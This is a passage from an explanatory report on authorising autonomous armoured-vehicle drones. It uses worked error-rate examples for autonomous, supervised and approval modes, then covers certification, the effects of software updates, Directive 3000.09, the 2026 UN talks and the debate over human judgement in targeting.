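4. Choose a mode that keeps serious errors within the limit.
5. Restrict the area, the duration and the type of target.
6. Decide in advance what will withdraw the permission.

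For the first step, suppose political leaders allow at most one grade 3 error per 1,000 objects that the drones examine. This is stricter than the earlier limit of 10, which also counted attacks on wrecks. If the commander keeps friendly troops out of the search area, the only grade 3 errors still possible are attacking a civilian vehicle and attacking a tank whose crew has surrendered.

For the second step, testers give the drone and unaided human crews the same scenes. The drone attacks 5% of the civilian vehicles and the human crews attack 4%. But the drone attacks 90% of the tanks whose occupants have surrendered, while the human crews attack only 10%. The recognition model detects tanks, and nothing in the software represents surrender. If surrenders were rare in the test, an average error rate would hide this gap.

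The third step depends on time. Suppose video reaches the operator one second late, a check takes six seconds, and the command to cancel takes another second to arrive. The operator then can't stop an error that begins less than eight seconds before impact, such as continuing an attack on a tank after it turns into a line of civilian cars. Training or a larger screen wouldn't help, so the protection has to work without a person. If the tank and the cars can approach each other at up to 25 metres a second, they can close 200 metres in eight seconds. The commander can therefore forbid any attack with civilian traffic within 200 metres of the target, which rules out the task where there is traffic everywhere.

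Approval mode is well suited to preventing attacks on a crew that has surrendered, because the drone waits for as long as the operator needs. Soldiers standing beside a tank with their hands up may stay there for minutes, and an operator with a clear image will usually recognise the surrender at a glance.

### The drone in three settings

For each kind of grade 3 error, an evaluator can estimate

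expected errors = protected objects × share the machine attacks × (1 − catch rate)

where protected objects are those the drone must not attack.

#### An open battlefield

Suppose reconnaissance finds 5 civilian vehicles and 2 tanks with surrendered crews among every 1,000 objects. The catch rates below are invented, and the rate for civilian vehicles comes first.

| Mode | Catch rates | Civilian vehicles attacked | Surrendered crews attacked | Total |
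|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | None | 0.25 | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| Supervised, six drones per operator | 30%, 40% | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Supervised, two drones per operator | 60%, 80% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Approval | 80%, 95% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

In autonomous mode the drone exceeds the limit of one, almost entirely because of surrenders. Supervised mode passes with two drones per operator but fails with six, because too many countdowns run out before the operator checks them. Approval is the safest mode, but tanks can escape while their nominations wait for review. A commander could reasonably choose supervised mode with two drones per operator and switch to approval when an operator has more than two, or when many enemy crews are likely to surrender.

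#### A town

Now suppose 600 of the 1,000 objects are civilian vehicles. The drone would attack 30 of them in autonomous mode, even without counting surrenders. An operator who caught 80% of these errors in approval mode would still let 6 attacks through, so approval alone would not be enough. To meet the limit, the operator would have to catch about 97%.

The commander can instead forbid the drone to search for its own targets and let it nominate only vehicles that a ground observer has reported as armoured. Suppose observers wrongly report 5 of the 600 civilian vehicles. A vehicle that fooled an observer is more likely to fool the model too, so assume the model nominates 40% of these vehicles instead of 5%, which is 2 of the 5. The operator catches 60% of those, which leaves 0.8 expected errors. This is within the limit, but the margin is too small to trust until testers have tried many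 more vehicles of this kind. With the 200-metre rule as well, the drone would rarely attack in a town. The commander would also have to judge the expected harm to people in nearby buildings before each attack.

#### A jammed area

Jamming removes the operator's catches, so in a jammed town the drone should hold its fire.

On a jammed strip of the open battlefield, autonomous mode fails with 2.05 expected errors, but it can pass with a narrower target type. Four of the 5 civilian vehicles are moving, but only a tenth of the surrendered tanks are. If the drone may attack only moving vehicles, the expected total falls to 0.20 + 0.18, or 0.38, which is within the limit. If half the enemy's tanks are parked, the restriction also halves the number of hits.

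Since nobody can recall the drone, the permission must expire before the situation can change much. If refugees raised the number of civilian vehicles from 5 to 50, all of them moving, the drone would attack about 2.5 of them on average. If the nearest village is half an hour away by car, a 15-minute search leaves some margin.

#### Withdrawing permission

The same formula can set the threshold for withdrawing supervised mode. With two drones per operator in this mode, surrenders account for 0.36 expected errors, so the total reaches one at 32 civilian vehicles per 1,000 objects. If reconnaissance counts more than that, the drones return to approval mode.

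Errors should also trigger a review. With 0.46 expected errors per 1,000 objects, the chance of two or more is about 8%, so two errors would strongly suggest that the estimates were wrong. A commander may prefer to suspend the permission after one error, because every drone with the same software could be about to repeat it.

Someone has to monitor a deployed system for the events that should trigger a change in its level of autonomy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report for which GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The Pentagon division that teaches its responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

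### Evidence for a wider permission

Commanders will want to widen a drone's permissions as it improves. One way to do this is task-based certification, which the Department of Defense recommends in its 2025 guidebook. Testers break a task into subtasks, choose measures such as accuracy and completion time, and check whether the system can do the whole task in realistic scenarios. The Department compares this with how human operators qualify step by step. Testers might first certify the drone to follow a tank that an operator has marked, then to nominate tanks on open ground, and only later to attack moving tanks through jamming. They could refuse to certify it for towns and still allow its use elsewhere.

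The Department concedes that realistic scenarios are expensive, that scoring complex decisions is partly subjective, and that the method assumes a system will keep gaining abilities. This assumption could become a problem, because an office that expects a new certificate every year has little reason to check whether the old ones are still valid. Separate certificates for two abilities also don't show that a system can use both at once, so testers have to certify the combination. A drone may recognise tanks well and navigate well without satellites but do badly when it has to do both, for example because the navigation software takes computing time from the recognition model.

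Human performance standards compare the drone with the measured performance of qualified people. The Department notes that some standards need experts to interpret them and may not suit new kinds of machine. Its tools for this method are still in development.

A subtler weakness is that tests designed for people leave out whatever the examiners take for granted. A vehicle-recognition exam for soldiers doesn't need to include a question on whether a tank's crew has its hands up, so a drone could get full marks and still attack 90% of surrendered crews. Testers have to add such questions. They should also measure people in the conditions of the task, since a benchmark from crews who had been awake for 30 hours would make the drone look better than it should.

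A performance growth curve tracks failures over time and forecasts when a system will be good enough. The Department suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. A common model from reliability engineering is

N(t) = λtᵝ

where N is the total number of errors after t flights. If β is below 1, errors are becoming rarer. Suppose the drone makes 20 wrong decisions in its first 100 flights and 40 in its first 400. Then β is 0.5 and λ is 2. The current error rate is the slope of the curve, λβtᵝ⁻¹, or 0.05 per flight. That is half the average over all 400 flights. To reach 0.01 per flight, the drone would need 10,000 flights in total.

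This forecast is useful for planning, but it can't justify a permission today. The Department warns that testers may choose an unsuitable model or estimate its parameters badly, and that most models don't account for changes in the environment. If testers moved from snow to dry fields after 200 flights, the curve would flatten even if the drone had not improved. Grade 3 errors need their own curve, because they could remain just as frequent while harmless errors disappeared.

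### What an update does to old evidence

Each improvement on a growth curve creates a new version of the drone. Results from the old version are evidence about the new one only where the two behave alike. Testers can look for differences by running both on the same saved images. Suppose the versions disagree on 60 images out of 10,000, and the new one is right on 50 of those. It is better overall, but it makes 10 errors that the old one did not. If those 10 images all show the same type of ambulance, the update has given the whole fleet a new and dangerous fault.

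A good flight record doesn't automatically carry over to a new version either. The earlier example of 300 independent trials without a wrong engagement put the error rate below about 1%, but only for the version that flew. Replaying the saved images through the new version helps, but they show only what the old version chose to fly towards. The new version might have flown elsewhere, so it also needs some live flights.

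Updating the machine can change an operator's catch rate even if the operator behaves as before. The careful operator in the earlier example caught 36 of the machine's 45 false nominations, or 80%. Suppose an update removes 25 obvious false nominations, all of which the operator used to catch. The operator now catches 11 of the remaining 20, or 55%, and 9 still end in attacks. The update makes the team no safer, although in autonomous mode it would cut wrong engagements from 45 to 20. An evaluator who applied the old catch rate to the new machine's 20 false nominations would expect only 4 wrong engagements by the team instead of the actual 9.

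Full retesting after every update would leave troops with old software for months, even though an enemy can change its camouflage in a day. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay and lets approvers issue interim, conditional or time-limited permissions when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The armoured-vehicle drone could use a similar arrangement. A new version would fly in approval mode for 30 days, and the targets it nominated would show what it would have attacked alone. The permission should then lapse unless somebody reviews the results, or the interim version will become permanent by default.

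### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. Its stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, whose causes included human error, human-machine interaction, lost communications, coding errors and cyberattacks, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Pentagon announced an updated edition in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told reporters that it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Senior officials must review covered autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the Pentagon can waive the review for an urgent military need (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

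The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that this phrase has no formal definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The phrase allows a procedure like the one above, but it sets no minimum catch rate or minimum time for checking.

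The boundary between categories is also unclear. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as the target group for a semi-autonomous weapon. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends drones after a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still carrying out the operator's selection. Limiting the area and duration of the search would help, but the drones would also need a way to tell those tanks from others nearby.

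In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 edition on 16 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new one since.

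Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance approved in April 2026 that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The guidance adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

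No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans or limits weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. Its 128 parties agreed on a non-binding text on 5 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States also sought flexibility on human judgement.

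Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It also reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An evaluator would need to measure these properties to judge whether a system can comply.

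In November the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. The committee wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

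### The dispute over human judgement

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue that a person must judge each use of force, at least in ground combat. In 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, which hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped, but he would not let it decide. He argues that matching statistical patterns can't replace a soldier's judgement of whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

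A famous case supports him. Keating recalls that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly decided not to alert his superiors when a computer reported an American missile launch. But people remember Petrov because he was right, so his story can't show how often officers catch false alarms. Ramos's own story is also awkward evidence for human judgement, since a trained person with several sources of information made the wrong decision.

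Others accept that people should decide but doubt that formal approval ensures they do. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. The person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The experiments with cadets and the two-year study of radiologists are better evidence than these opinions, although neither involved combat.

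Ramos could accept all this, because he wants a person to exercise judgement, not just press a button. The two positions lead to different rules when a government writes them into law. If the law requires a person to approve every attack, someone who spends a few seconds on each target could satisfy it. Requiring an effective check would forbid that, but the law would also need a test of effectiveness, such as a minimum share of errors caught.

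A third view, which Heller shares, is that autonomy can reduce errors in some tasks. Even Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. The Patriot shootdowns, however, are a reason not to assume that airspace is a simple environment. The best measured support for this view comes from civilian experiments, where Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person usually made the result worse if the AI alone was better than people. No published combat data seem to compare the same weapon's wrong engagements with and without an operator.

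Joseph Chapa, a military ethicist and former officer, told the same hearing that policymakers should ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, rather than focus only on how autonomous it is. Error records could settle part of the dispute if they separated errors by environment and kind.

Ramos's factual claim would be hard to defend if machines acting alone in crowded streets made fewer grade 3 errors than people or teams, including fewer errors about surrender and unusual behaviour. His moral claim, that a person should answer for each decision to kill, does not depend on error rates. There would be less reason to doubt quick approvals if operators with ten seconds and a small picture still caught nearly all planted errors after months of accurate nominations.

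The case for autonomy would be weaker if a machine that did well on the test range made many more false nominations in the field, or if operators reliably caught errors the machine could not detect itself. Fewer total errors would not be enough to justify autonomy. If a drone made half as many wrong engagements as human crews, but most were attacks on people trying to surrender, few commanders could defend letting it attack alone.
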